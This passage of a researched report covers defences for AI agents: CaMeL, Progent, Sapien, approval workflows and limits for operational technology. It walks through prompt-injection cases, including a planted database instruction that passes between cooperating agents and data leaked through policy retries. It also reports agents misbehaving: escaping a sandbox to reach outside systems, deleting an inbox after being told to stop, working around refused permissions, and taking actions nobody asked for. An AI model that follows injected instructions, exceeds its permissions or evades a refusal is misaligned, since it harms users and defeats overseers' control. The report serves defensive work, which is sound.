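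CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, combines such labels with a strict division between planning and reading. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain its parts. Suppose Ana asks the assistant to send Chloe the delivery date from the supplier's latest email:

1. A planning model sees Ana's request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the date, looks up Chloe's address and sends the message.
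2. Ordinary software, called an interpreter, runs the program and fetches the email.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the date.
4. The interpreter stores the date with labels showing where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before the message goes out, a security policy checks the recipient, the content and their labels, then allows or refuses the action.

If the supplier's email contains a hidden instruction to forward the price list, the program won't follow it, because it has no step for that. The instruction also can't reach the planning model, which has already finished planning.

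The attacker can still change the data. A false delivery date would get through if the policy allows dates from suppliers. If Ana had asked the assistant to reply to whatever address the email gave, the attacker could also have chosen the recipient. The labels address this second case by marking the address as coming from an untrusted email, so that a policy can block sending anything confidential to it.

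### How many tasks does CaMeL complete?

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 harmless tasks in office work, Slack, banking and travel. Testers can plant prompt injections in these tasks. Later tests of CaMeL on AgentDojo gave very different results, depending largely on whether the security policies were on. *SecureClaw* (2026) compares CaMeL with a rival design on the whole benchmark. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL three times on each of the 16 banking tasks and compared it with their own agent, Randori. The banking results below are for OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

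| Test | Harmless tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, whole benchmark (SecureClaw) | 29 of 97 (30%) | 0 of 629 |
| CaMeL, banking, policies on (Garby and colleagues) | 18 of 48 (38%) | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, banking, policies off (Garby and colleagues) | 32 of 48 (67%) | 1 of 240 |
| Randori, banking, policies on (Garby and colleagues) | 36 of 48 (75%) | 2 of 432 |

With the policies off, CaMeL still separates planning from reading, and that separation alone stopped nearly every attack. Turning the policies on reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half. These tests come from papers presenting competing designs, and *SecureClaw* used an adapted version of CaMeL, so a company that configured CaMeL carefully for its own tools might get better results.

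*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) compared CaMeL with undefended agents on AssetOpsBench, in which one agent delegates professional tasks to four specialists. Putting CaMeL on every agent, with no policies, lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The average loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, seemingly because better models write better plans. Adding policies would probably increase the loss.

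Many failures occur because CaMeL commits to a plan before reading the data. If Ana asks the assistant to deal with whatever is urgent in her inbox, that could mean booking a courier or correcting an invoice, but the planning model must write the plan without reading her emails. An ordinary agent reads the emails and then decides. Peters-Gill and colleagues also saw plans continue with the wrong data, when one agent couldn't find figures for the requested period and returned figures for a different period. *MetaPermit* (2026) attributes other unfinished tasks to CaMeL's strict format, in which the planning model must write a single well-formed program and each tool call must carry the data labels the policy requires.

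CaMeL's benefit is getting harder to measure. In a version of AgentDojo for groups of agents, planted attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against undefended GPT-4.1 agents but never in 949 attempts against undefended GPT-5.5 agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this may reflect the benchmark's attacks rather than immunity, since attackers who adapt to a model have succeeded against every leading model in a large trial. A company using a recent model may therefore see CaMeL's drawbacks in its own tests but no attacks that CaMeL prevents. The reason to use CaMeL is that its protection doesn't depend on the model recognising new attacks.

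### What later designs changed

CaMeL's protection can fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent read a database of job applicants, another sent notifications, and a third coordinated them. All three used CaMeL. They planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outsider, then asked the system to send Julie a summary on Slack. The coordinating agent included the summary in its written request to the notification agent. The notification agent trusted the whole request, including the planted instruction, and sent both the Slack message and the email.

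Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data through separate channels. For example, the notification agent's planning model receives the instruction "send the provided content to the recipient" but not the content. This reduced the attack success rate in the group version of AgentDojo from 0.2% to zero, but lowered task completion on AssetOpsBench by a further 3.2 points on average.

Garby and colleagues found gaps in how CaMeL tracks secret data. Suppose a program sets a note to "rich" and changes it only if a customer's secret balance is low. When the balance is high, the change never runs, so CaMeL doesn't mark the note as secret, and a later step can reveal it to an outsider. CaMeL's retries of failed plans can also leak information, because whether a policy blocked an attempt may answer a yes-or-no question about secret data. Fourteen such answers are enough to identify a four-digit PIN.

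Randori is built in a programming language whose tracking rules were proved correct with a computer proof checker. Randori also lets a plan declare in advance that it will trust a particular piece of outside data, which allows some tasks that strict policies forbid. Both successful attacks on Randori exploited this. The user had asked it to make whatever payment was specified in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Labels can't prevent this, because the task was to follow the file. For work like this, the company needs a payment limit or a person who checks the bill.

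Other designs change when or where the checks happen. Nikolaou and colleagues check CaMeL's plan before it runs, so that forbidden steps are found before the agent starts work and the planning model can try to repair the plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the method to agents that operate a computer through its screen, using a separate model to interpret the screenshots.

Protecting data can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes only slightly, or even increase it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) reports a modest loss for FIDES, which labels data and hides selected parts of it from the planning model. *Environment Steering* reports that its policies raised average task completion on AgentDojo by 12.7% compared with no defence, and cut successful attacks by 23.7%. But the policies also blocked some safe actions by Kimi K2.5, which was already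 close to perfect without them.

All of these designs need someone to decide which sources are trustworthy and who may read what. A company that hasn't classified its files can't give CaMeL useful labels. For its first email assistant, such a company will usually get more protection for its money by cleaning up permissions and restricting outside messages than by installing a research design.

### Copies with the provider, in memory and in logs

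Even if an agent never sends a file to an attacker, the file's contents may end up somewhere the company didn't intend, most obviously with the AI provider. OpenAI notes that an agent running on a company's own computer may still send prompts, retrieved text and tool results to a model hosted elsewhere. CaMeL doesn't prevent this, because although its reading model has no tools, a provider that hosts the model still receives the email it reads.

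Before connecting the agent, the company should settle how long the provider keeps the data, who can see it and whether the provider may train models on it. The company can mask data that must not leave its systems, or run an open-weight model on its own servers, which it then has to secure itself.

An agent's memory can carry data from one customer's work into another's. Ana's assistant might save a discount it found in Chloe's files, then mention it weeks later in a draft to a different client. An attack can also persist in memory, and one of the 11 cases that Christodorescu and colleagues examined targeted ChatGPT's long-term memory. OpenAI advises companies to isolate and review stored context, and to test that it can't silently redirect sensitive actions. In practice, this means giving each user and client a separate memory, keeping the original labels on stored data, and setting a date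 to delete it.

Logs can also record secrets by accident. In Goel's example, a build tool fails and writes API keys into an error message, which the agent can then read. OpenAI recommends keeping references to the data and a record of each decision, rather than copying all the content. An investigator who needs the original document can then open it under its normal access rules. This works only while the original exists unchanged, so the company should keep a protected copy of any outside email or web page that led the agent to take a consequential action.

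## When may an agent act on production systems and critical infrastructure?

An organisation also has to decide which actions an agent may complete by itself on a production system, one that customers or staff depend on. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise sorting actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and choosing safeguards to match.

Impact and likelihood work as they do in a risk register. Reversibility is harder to judge because it often has a time limit. Suppose an agent that manages a theatre's ticket website cuts a price from $40 to $4 by mistake. An engineer can correct the price in seconds. But if the site sells 10 tickets a minute and nobody notices for 50 minutes, the theatre has lost $36 on each of 500 tickets, or $18,000. An alert within five minutes would limit the loss to $1,800.

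### A ladder of actions

| Rung | Example at the theatre | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Look at server logs and sales figures | A read-only credential and limits on where the data can go |
| Propose | Draft a price change or a software fix | A credential that can't put the draft into effect |
| Make a reversible change | Restart a web server | A rate limit, an alert and a tested way to undo the change |
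| Make an irreversible change | Delete customer records or email 40,000 customers | A person's approval, enforced outside the agent, or no permission at all |

The theatre should rate each action by the most harm the agent could do with the permission. Restarting one of 20 web servers is reversible and hardly noticeable, but restarting all 20 on a Saturday evening would stop sales, so the permission should cover only one at a time. The theatre should also consider how likely harm is. If the agent also reads customers' emails, strangers can try to mislead it, so the theatre might require approval even for a price change.

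Agents can do a lot of useful work by proposing changes. In an example from OpenAI, a coding agent fixes a bug in a private code repository. It can read the code, run approved tests and open a draft change, but it can't put anything into production. If the repository contains instructions to install an unapproved component and disable a security test, the agent may draft something harmful, but the repository's rules block the change before it reaches production.

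Commercial agents already use similar tiers of permission. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the coding agent Claude Code can read and search files freely. It can also edit files inside the project, because programmers can review those edits in their version history. Most other actions, such as running commands and fetching web pages, go through a further check. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes three tiers in OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites. Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines high-risk operations.

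### Safeguards that work when nobody is watching

A test environment is separate from production only if an agent working there cannot reach any production credential, as the PocketOS deletion showed. The environment should also have no network route to production, and it should use invented customer records because test systems often have weaker protection.

Isolated execution means running the agent's commands in a sandbox, such as a virtual machine that contains only the files and connections the task needs. If the agent deletes everything in the sandbox, only copies are lost. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability and any task that needs wider network access breaks the isolation.

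An agent can also escape a sandbox. In a test that became public in July 2026, OpenAI ran several models on a benchmark of hacking ability with the usual safeguards off. The models reached the internet partly by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in third-party software that OpenAI hosted, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's advice on the case (ASD, 2026). They then got into Hugging Face's systems while trying to obtain the benchmark's solution. Ordinary isolation protects well against a mistaken deletion, but a test of hacking ability needs a network with no route to outside systems.

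A rate limit gives people time to notice a mistake. If the theatre's agent may restart only one server every ten minutes, it needs more than three hours to restart all 20. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods, which are small units of running software. The agent had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. An automated check caught the commands, but a limit of ten pods an hour would have contained the damage even if the check had failed.

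Backups and logs should be kept in accounts that the agent has no credentials for. The Five Eyes agencies want agents to have no write access to logs and a person to review any request to delete logs. Otherwise, an agent told to free up disk space might delete the logs as clutter.

Rollback, which means returning a system to an earlier state, is easier for software than for data. If the agent reorganises the bookings database at noon and an engineer finds a fault at 2 pm, restoring the noon backup erases two hours of bookings. The theatre should rehearse the whole rollback on a copy, including recovering those bookings, before it treats such a change as reversible.

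### Who decides when to ask for approval?

The Five Eyes agencies want the people who design or operate a system, not the agent, to decide which actions need human approval. An agent that wrongly classes a deletion as harmless will probably also class it as not needing approval. Telling an agent to ask first is not enough either. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox and did not stop when told to.

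The system that carries out the action should therefore reject it unless it receives a valid approval. A person's refusal needs enforcement too. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee had refused several permission requests, but the agent continued with another approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it still respected the intended boundary. Refusing one deletion command doesn't protect a folder if the agent can delete it with another, so the company should remove the agent's right to delete the folder.

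### How carefully do people check?

Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts; an earlier figure was 93%. Most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. To measure how carefully users review prompts, researchers need to know which ones users should refuse.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked it. The rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers had less to lose than programmers working on their own code, and Anthropic was arguing for automated checks. But low stakes alone don't explain why the rate fell as the sessions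 went on.

Yan studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised a simulated assistant for a day of emails, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user requested, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's stated restrictions.

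| Study | Requests people should have refused | Share of those they approved |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ordinary prompts | 1 per session | 86% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompts | 6 of 12 | 55% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 40% |

People did worst when bad requests were rare, as they would usually be at work. The tasks and participants differed too much to show that rarity was the cause. Some of Yan's cases were mild. For example, 88% of the people who were asked about every action let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. Even so, no company should assume that its reviewers will catch most dangerous requests.

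Inadequate review by users also contributes to real damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that inadequate review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, including some of the same reports, the approval prompt was uninformative, for example because it named a script without saying what the script would do. These reports can't show how often approval fails, because few people report cases where nothing went wrong.

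### Making approval more useful

One remedy is for agents to ask for approval less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited, and its modelling suggests that sending a person more requests can make the outcome worse. If an engineer at the theatre has 50 minutes a day for approvals, they can spend five minutes on each of ten requests but only ten seconds on each of 300. According to the Singapore Consensus, Microsoft told NIST that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a human reviewer. The Consensus also reports that Google DeepMind researchers expect attackers to exploit approval fatigue. A cap on the number of requests an agent can make would limit such attacks and alert someone to the surge in requests.

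People may also judge a plan better than a single step. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users probably reject some plans because they prefer another method rather than because they have a safety concern, but the rejections suggest that people read the plans.

Another remedy is to show the reviewer what the action would accomplish. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the filename looks harmless, so an ordinary approval prompt gives the reviewer no reason to refuse.

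Their alternative shows the user's original restriction beside a statement that the file contains raw invoice rows. Reviewers approved 24.2% of the forbidden requests with this display, 32.5% with a full log of the agent's actions, and 55.0% with an ordinary prompt. The study was too small to establish that the display was better than the log. Reviewers using the display took a median of 33 seconds, about twice as long as with the ordinary prompt, and approved slightly fewer legitimate requests. The display also depends on software that traces where each file came from. In a separate test, that software caught 89.2% of violations, and a reviewer would get no warning of the rest.

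In Yan's study, people who set rules for an agent in advance blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who had to approve every action. The 35 people who set rules chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Setting the rules may have made them feel safer, though the study can't establish that. A company should set the most important rules itself, such as never letting an agent delete customer records, rather than leave them to each employee.

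The most ambitious remedy is automated review, as in Claude Code's auto mode, where a second model checks actions in place of the user. Anthropic does not show this model the agent's explanations or the content the agent has read, so that neither can persuade it to approve something. In the experiment with paid testers, the second model blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have blocked 943.

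The automated check still lets some dangerous actions through, as Willison pointed out about the remaining 11%. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In most of those misses, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic also reports that none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models with auto mode on. But only about 0.09% succeeded against its latest models without the check, so the test shows little about what the check adds.

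Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Given how badly its testers did, this makes sense only if the review is very different from clicking through prompts. The reviewer should see few requests, have time to investigate them, and preferably not be the person waiting for the job to finish. A company can measure how well this works by occasionally inserting a harmless request that a careful reviewer would refuse.

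### Widening access in phases

The Five Eyes agencies recommend increasing an agent's access and autonomy gradually, and reducing them after failures. The theatre might do it like this:

| Phase | What the agent may do | Evidence before the next phase | What should reverse the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Work on a copy of the website | Planted instructions cause no harm outside the copy | A new way out of the test environment |
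| Advise | Read live logs and recommend restarts | Engineers agree with 300 recommendations in a row | Worse advice after a model update |
| Act within limits | Restart one server every ten minutes | Alerts, stop orders and rollback all work in drills | A failed drill or an unexplained restart |
| Act more widely | Change some server settings | A separate review for each further permission | Any change outside the approved settings |

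A good record can justify letting an agent make reversible changes long before it justifies irreversible ones. After 300 correct recommendations in a row, the theatre can be fairly confident that the agent's error rate is below 1%, because an agent that was wrong 1% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of such a run, assuming the cases were independent. At 50 restarts a week, a 1% error rate would still mean about one mistaken restart every two weeks. That may be tolerable for restarts but not for deleting customer records. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 correct recommendations in a row.

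Before any expansion, OpenAI wants the security team to document credible failures and abuses, what can influence the agent's decisions, and which sensitive actions need approval. It also recommends practising how to respond to a compromised tool and an attempt to transfer sensitive data before giving an agent broad autonomy.

Reducing access should be quicker than increasing it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend automatic triggers that restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. The theatre could also let any engineer on duty reduce the agent's access immediately, but require the system's owner to approve an increase. This is practical only if the staff still know how to run the website without the agent.

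### Operational technology

Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as pumps, turbines and production lines. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by nine agencies in seven countries, sets stricter limits for AI in these systems. A wrong command can injure people or damage machinery, and restoring from a backup cannot undo that harm.

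Plants put safety and availability first, whereas office security often prioritises confidentiality. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) explains that office networks can often tolerate some downtime, but an interruption at a plant can have physical consequences. Encryption can be a problem if it delays a time-critical command. CISA generally considers digital signatures safer than full encryption, because if messages remain readable, an expired certificate won't halt operations. Some data, such as network diagrams and engineering drawings, should still be kept confidential because it would help an attacker.

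These priorities also change what should happen when access controls fail. An online shop can refuse every request when its access service breaks down, but a plant must still let its operators close a valve in an emergency. CISA therefore calls emergency access "non-negotiable" and recommends closely audited accounts for it. The agent doesn't need the same exception. Its access can end when the access service breaks down, because operators and conventional automation keep the plant running.

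The 2025 principles conclude that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments. A model can produce a plausible but false answer, and it may respond too slowly for equipment with strict timing. The principles also warn that when AI controls equipment directly, a problem can escalate before operators notice. They advise limiting such control unless a person is involved, and keeping the ability to switch back to conventional automation or manual operation.

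CISA and its partners prefer designs in which the plant sends data out and the AI system has no lasting connection back in. A device called a data diode can enforce this in hardware by letting data travel in only one direction. For example, a pump's pressure readings could pass through a diode to a server in the business network, where an agent analyses them. An attacker who took complete control of the agent still couldn't send the pump a command through that link.

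A person then has to apply the agent's advice to the pump, which takes time. The principles describe a hypothetical system that has read-only access to a plant's data and predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. That gives an engineer plenty of time to check the prediction against a vibration sensor and schedule a repair. One-way data flow would be much less suitable for a fault that needs correcting within seconds, which a plant would normally handle with conventional automation.

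A person can still follow bad advice from an AI system, so CISA and its partners recommend training operators to check AI outputs against other sensors and to keep their manual skills. They also want plants to test AI systems on dedicated equipment, then on realistic systems outside production, before any trial in the plant.

### What are plants doing in 2026?

In many of the available examples, AI only advises operators. Honeywell (2025), which makes industrial control systems, announced a pilot with TotalEnergies at the Port Arthur refinery, where an assistant helps operators make decisions. ManufacturingTomorrow reports that AI at Chevron's El Segundo refinery recommends actions on the operator's console when a critical alarm goes off.

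*Honeywell Launches AI Platform for Autonomous Control Room Operations at Borouge Facility* (Mahajan, 2026) describes a live trial at Borouge's petrochemical plant in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi, in which AI agents handled abnormal conditions on behalf of operators. The companies called it the industry's first live deployment of autonomous AI operations. ManufacturingTomorrow reports that the system could run a furnace and a gas unit without human intervention in specific failure scenarios. In *Industrial AI Is Ready for More Authority*, an article from Honeywell, Ford (2026) argues that operators' trust will matter as much as technical capability in determining how much authority such systems get.

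Honeywell's accounts of the trial are better evidence that it happened than that it was safe, because Honeywell sells the system. The trial goes well beyond read-only advice, but it is sensibly limited to specific scenarios. The IEEE Computer Society describes the move towards autonomous control as slow, with most industrial deployments still at an early stage.

Other plants widen access in phases, as the Five Eyes agencies recommend. PTQ (2026), a trade magazine for refiners, describes AI controllers that start by making real-time recommendations. Operators compare these with their own judgement before the controllers adjust the process directly.

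### Agents in cyber defence

In cyber defence, waiting for approval can be dangerous. If an attacker is copying files from a laptop at 2 gigabytes a minute and a manager takes 20 minutes to approve disconnecting it, the attacker gets 40 gigabytes. An agent could disconnect the laptop in seconds without waiting for approval.

ASD wrote in July 2026 that agents could become a "powerful force multiplier" for defenders. It advised organisations to begin with lower-risk uses before expanding an agent's autonomy and privileges, to keep human approval for high-impact actions, and to make sure they can stop an agent's actions and reverse them where necessary. This advice supports treating the Five Eyes rule on low-risk tasks as a starting point.

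OpenAI's guide suggests a way to combine speed with approval. A company approves certain limited responses in advance, the agent carries them out when needed, and people keep control of serious or ambiguous cases. To choose those responses, the company can compare the cost of waiting with the cost of a false alarm. Let p be the probability that an alert is real, L the loss that immediate action would prevent, and C the cost of acting on a false alarm. Acting at once is cheaper on average when:

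p × L > (1 − p) × C

Suppose acting immediately on a real alert would prevent a $20,000 loss. If disconnecting an employee's laptop by mistake costs $100 in lost work, the agent should act whenever the alert has more than about a 0.5% chance of being real. If disconnecting the ticket website by mistake costs $60,000 in lost sales, the chance has to exceed 75%. The theatre could approve laptop disconnections in advance and require a person to decide whether to disconnect the website.

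An attacker might try to trigger false alarms until the agent has disconnected half the company's laptops. The theatre should therefore cap the number of laptops the agent can disconnect in an hour and make sure staff can reconnect them quickly.

A false alarm at a plant may lead to a physical accident, because disconnecting a controller in response could stop a pump or leave operators unable to monitor the equipment. CISA advises plants to define in advance when and where to disconnect systems, and to name the people authorised to do it. An agent can still save time by collecting the evidence and alerting the right person immediately.

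## Do access limits work, and do organisations apply them?

In experiments, limits enforced outside the model stop most attacks on agents, and some recent systems do this with only a small drop in the number of tasks agents complete. Surveys suggest that many organisations do not yet apply such limits.

### What the experiments found

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a program that sits between an agent and its tools and blocks every tool call that its current policy doesn't permit. Suppose a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email:

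1. A language model reads the request and writes the first policy, which lets the agent search for that email and do nothing else.
2. The list asks for a summary of recent emails on Slack, so the model proposes adding the tools for that.
3. A solver, which settles logical questions with certainty, compares the two policies. The new one permits more, so it needs approval.
4. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model narrows the policy to messages sent to that name. Narrowing takes effect automatically.
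5. A recent email contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If it fools the model into proposing that permission, the solver detects another expansion, which the approver can refuse.

In tests with OpenAI's GPT-4o, Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, the benchmark also used for CaMeL, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark, ASB. Shi and colleagues report that agents completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it. Only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval.

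In these tests, Progent approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The solver's check therefore stopped nothing, and the low rates depended on the policy-writing model not following the planted instructions. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also warns that malicious text in a tool's output may lead Progent to relax its policy. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded on AgentDojo. But busy employees approve many requests they should refuse, so a company shouldn't expect the same result.

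*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a newer system from Google, keeps untrusted text away from the model that writes the policy by giving it only the user's request and the tools' documentation. The policy can also depend on what the agent has already done. If a user asks the agent to refund whoever sent money last week, a simple list of permitted tools would let it send any amount to anyone. Sapien can require the agent to read the transaction history first, then limit the payment to a sender and an amount that appear in it.

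Tiffany and colleagues also used a harsher test. They assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent completely, and checked whether any sequence of permitted tool calls could achieve the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, Sapien's policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks, compared with 83–87% for a list of permitted tools. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks with more than 600 tools, they tested attacks that misused the tools each task needed. Sapien ruled out 65% of these attacks, compared with 32% for the list.

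Two other designs from autumn 2026 issue a separate permission for each action. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) gives the agent a signed token that is valid, for example, for one payment within 30 seconds. It also refuses a payment if the recipient's name appears only in untrusted text. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) divides the work between a planner, a policy gate, an executor and an auditor, and ties each approval to the exact command that will run.

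| System and test | Attacks that succeeded | Effect on legitimate work |
|---|---|---|
| Progent, AgentDojo | 1.0% (39.9% without it) | Little change |
| Progent, ASB | 3.9% (70.3% without it) | Little change |
| AGENTCAP, two benchmarks, GPT-5.4 | 0% | Completed tasks within 4.18 percentage points of the undefended agent's |
| Jing's four roles, 313 cases | 7.7% (98.3% without them) | 11.1% of legitimate actions refused |
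| Sapien, AgentDojo, attacker controls the agent | 5–7% | 1–5 fewer of 97 tasks completed |
| Sapien, Toolathlon, attacker controls the agent | 35% | Completion rate within 4% of the undefended agent's |

The table doesn't show that Progent is better than Sapien, because Progent's figures include attacks that the agent's model would have ignored anyway, while Sapien's test didn't count the model's own resistance as protection. Sapien's figures are more useful to a company that wants to know how much protection remains if the model fails to resist an attack.

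The results also depend on who wrote the policies. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote AGENTCAP's policies for each type of work in AgentDojo, so their zero shows what a policy can achieve when its writer knows the work well. They also ran each test only once. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) used an even easier test, in which the first policy came from the same labels used to grade the results. Neither that policy nor a second one, written by hand without the labels, let any unsafe actions through. But the same researchers wrote both, and they acknowledge that the agreement doesn't prove the policies correct.

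Even allowing for this, Sapien reduces completed work much less than CaMeL did in the tests with its policies on. Writing a Sapien policy also takes time. It took 43–100 seconds per task on AgentDojo, depending on the model, and an average of 148 seconds on Toolathlon. This would be too long for looking up one order, but hardly noticeable in a task that takes an hour. On Toolathlon tasks that the agent completed both with and without Sapien, it needed about 20% fewer steps with Sapien, probably because the policy gave it an outline of the work.

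### Why no policy fits exactly

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) illustrates the difficulty of limiting an agent's access with a coding assistant connected to GitHub, where programmers store code. One common type of access token lets the assistant use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can reach. Summarising the open issues in one repository takes only two read-only tools, so this token would give a misled assistant far too much access. A token limited to those two tools would suit the task, but it would block the assistant if the user then asked it to fix a failing build, which requires changing code.

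Writing a new policy for each task reduces the problem, but the writer still has to guess what the agent will find. In one of Sapien's failures, the user asked about the "London Luxury Hotel", but the database listed it as "London Luxury", so the policy blocked a legitimate action. In another case, the user asked the agent to carry out a to-do list, which included replying to an email. The list of permitted tools left out email because the user hadn't explicitly asked to send any.

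Policies can also be too loose, even when the writer understands the task perfectly. One planted attack on Toolathlon told the agent to change a rejected job candidate's result to "strong hire" in a summary of interview feedback. The agent had to write that summary anyway, and a rule about which file it may write doesn't check whether the contents are true. Of the Toolathlon attacks that Sapien failed to rule out, 84% involved questions of meaning like this one. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a system that limits what agents can delegate. Only 18 of 609 task-attack pairs led to a successful attack, but in 14 of those the attacker wanted the same type of action as the user.

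Access limits are much better at stopping an agent from emailing a stranger than at stopping it from writing something false in a report. To catch false statements, a company has to check the report against the original records.

A wrong refusal can also cost more than one action. AGENTCAP gives each agent a trust score, which starts at 0.8 and falls by 30% after each refused or abnormal action:

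0.8 → 0.56 → 0.392 → 0.274

With the default settings, the agent loses permission to make changes after the second such action and all its access after the third. This sensibly contains an agent that keeps testing the limits. But each normal action closes only 1% of the gap between the score and 1, and the example banking policy requires a score of at least 0.8 to send money. After a single mistaken refusal, the agent would need 79 normal actions before it could make another payment.

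After a refusal, it is better to help the agent find a permitted route. *APPA* (2026) tested an agent with and without two features that help it recover from refusals. Removing one feature reduced the share of tasks completed to 35.0%, and removing the other reduced it to 56.5%. No attacks succeeded in either case, so the features helped the agent complete tasks without weakening the protection. Showing the agent which condition it failed, as Sapien does, may help for the same reason.

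Parkinson and colleagues propose something more ambitious, which is to make the agent pay for access. The owner sets a small baseline of permissions that cost nothing and an outer limit on what the agent may request. Anything in between uses up a budget that refills over time. The cost also rises as the session approaches the three properties in Meta's Rule of Two: untrusted content, sensitive data, and a way to change or send something. Without surcharges, the cost per minute is:

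cost = (total weight of extra permissions) ÷ (1 − share of the three properties present)

Reading has a weight of 1 and writing a weight of 3. Suppose the coding assistant has read public issues, which strangers can write. Its session then has one of the three properties, and reading the code of a public repository uses 1 ÷ (1 − 1/3) = 1.5 units a minute. Adding permission to change the code gives the session a second property and raises the rate to (1 + 3) ÷ (1 − 2/3) = 12 units a minute. A third property would make the rate infinite, so the system refuses any permission that would add it.

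In one example, the assistant reads the code for six minutes, then requests write access for the next six and gives it up when the build is fixed. This costs 93 units, including a small surcharge for the second request. Requesting both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have cost 240. A planner that minimises spending would therefore hold write access for six minutes instead of 20.

Parkinson and colleagues haven't tested this proposal on a real agent, and they chose the numbers only to illustrate the idea. Models may well ignore the prices. In a study the paper cites, six of 11 models chose an unnecessarily powerful tool in more than 30% of 544 scenarios. The budget limits how much access an agent holds and for how long, but a misled agent can leak a file in seconds. In the paper's simulated attack, the absolute ban on combining all three properties prevented the leak, while the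 budget only limited how many private repositories the agent could read. A company can adopt that ban without the pricing.

### Permissions that become dangerous together

All these systems examine what an agent may do, but some risks appear only when several agents work together. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) argues that reviewing permissions one at a time misses two such risks. The first is gatekeeping, where an agent cannot access something sensitive itself but can approve access for others. The second is composition, where an agent can achieve more by influencing other agents than it could with its own permissions.

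Consider an invented company with two agents:

| Agent | May read | May do |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier agent | Invoices and approval decisions | Add notes to supplier files; pay approved invoices |
| Approval agent | Supplier files and contracts | Approve invoices |

A reviewer would probably pass both agents. The supplier agent can't pay without approval and the approval agent can't pay at all, so the company appears to have separated payment from approval. But suppose a criminal sends an invoice with hidden text that causes the supplier agent to add a false note to the supplier's file that someone has confirmed the new bank details by phone. The approval agent reads the note and approves the invoice, and the supplier agent pays it, with both agents staying within their permissions throughout.

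Parisel's method looks for this pattern. It first asks whether one agent can write something that another reads, or whether the two can communicate directly. It then measures how far apart their permissions are in the company's structure:

distance = sensitivity × 2^−(2D + 1)

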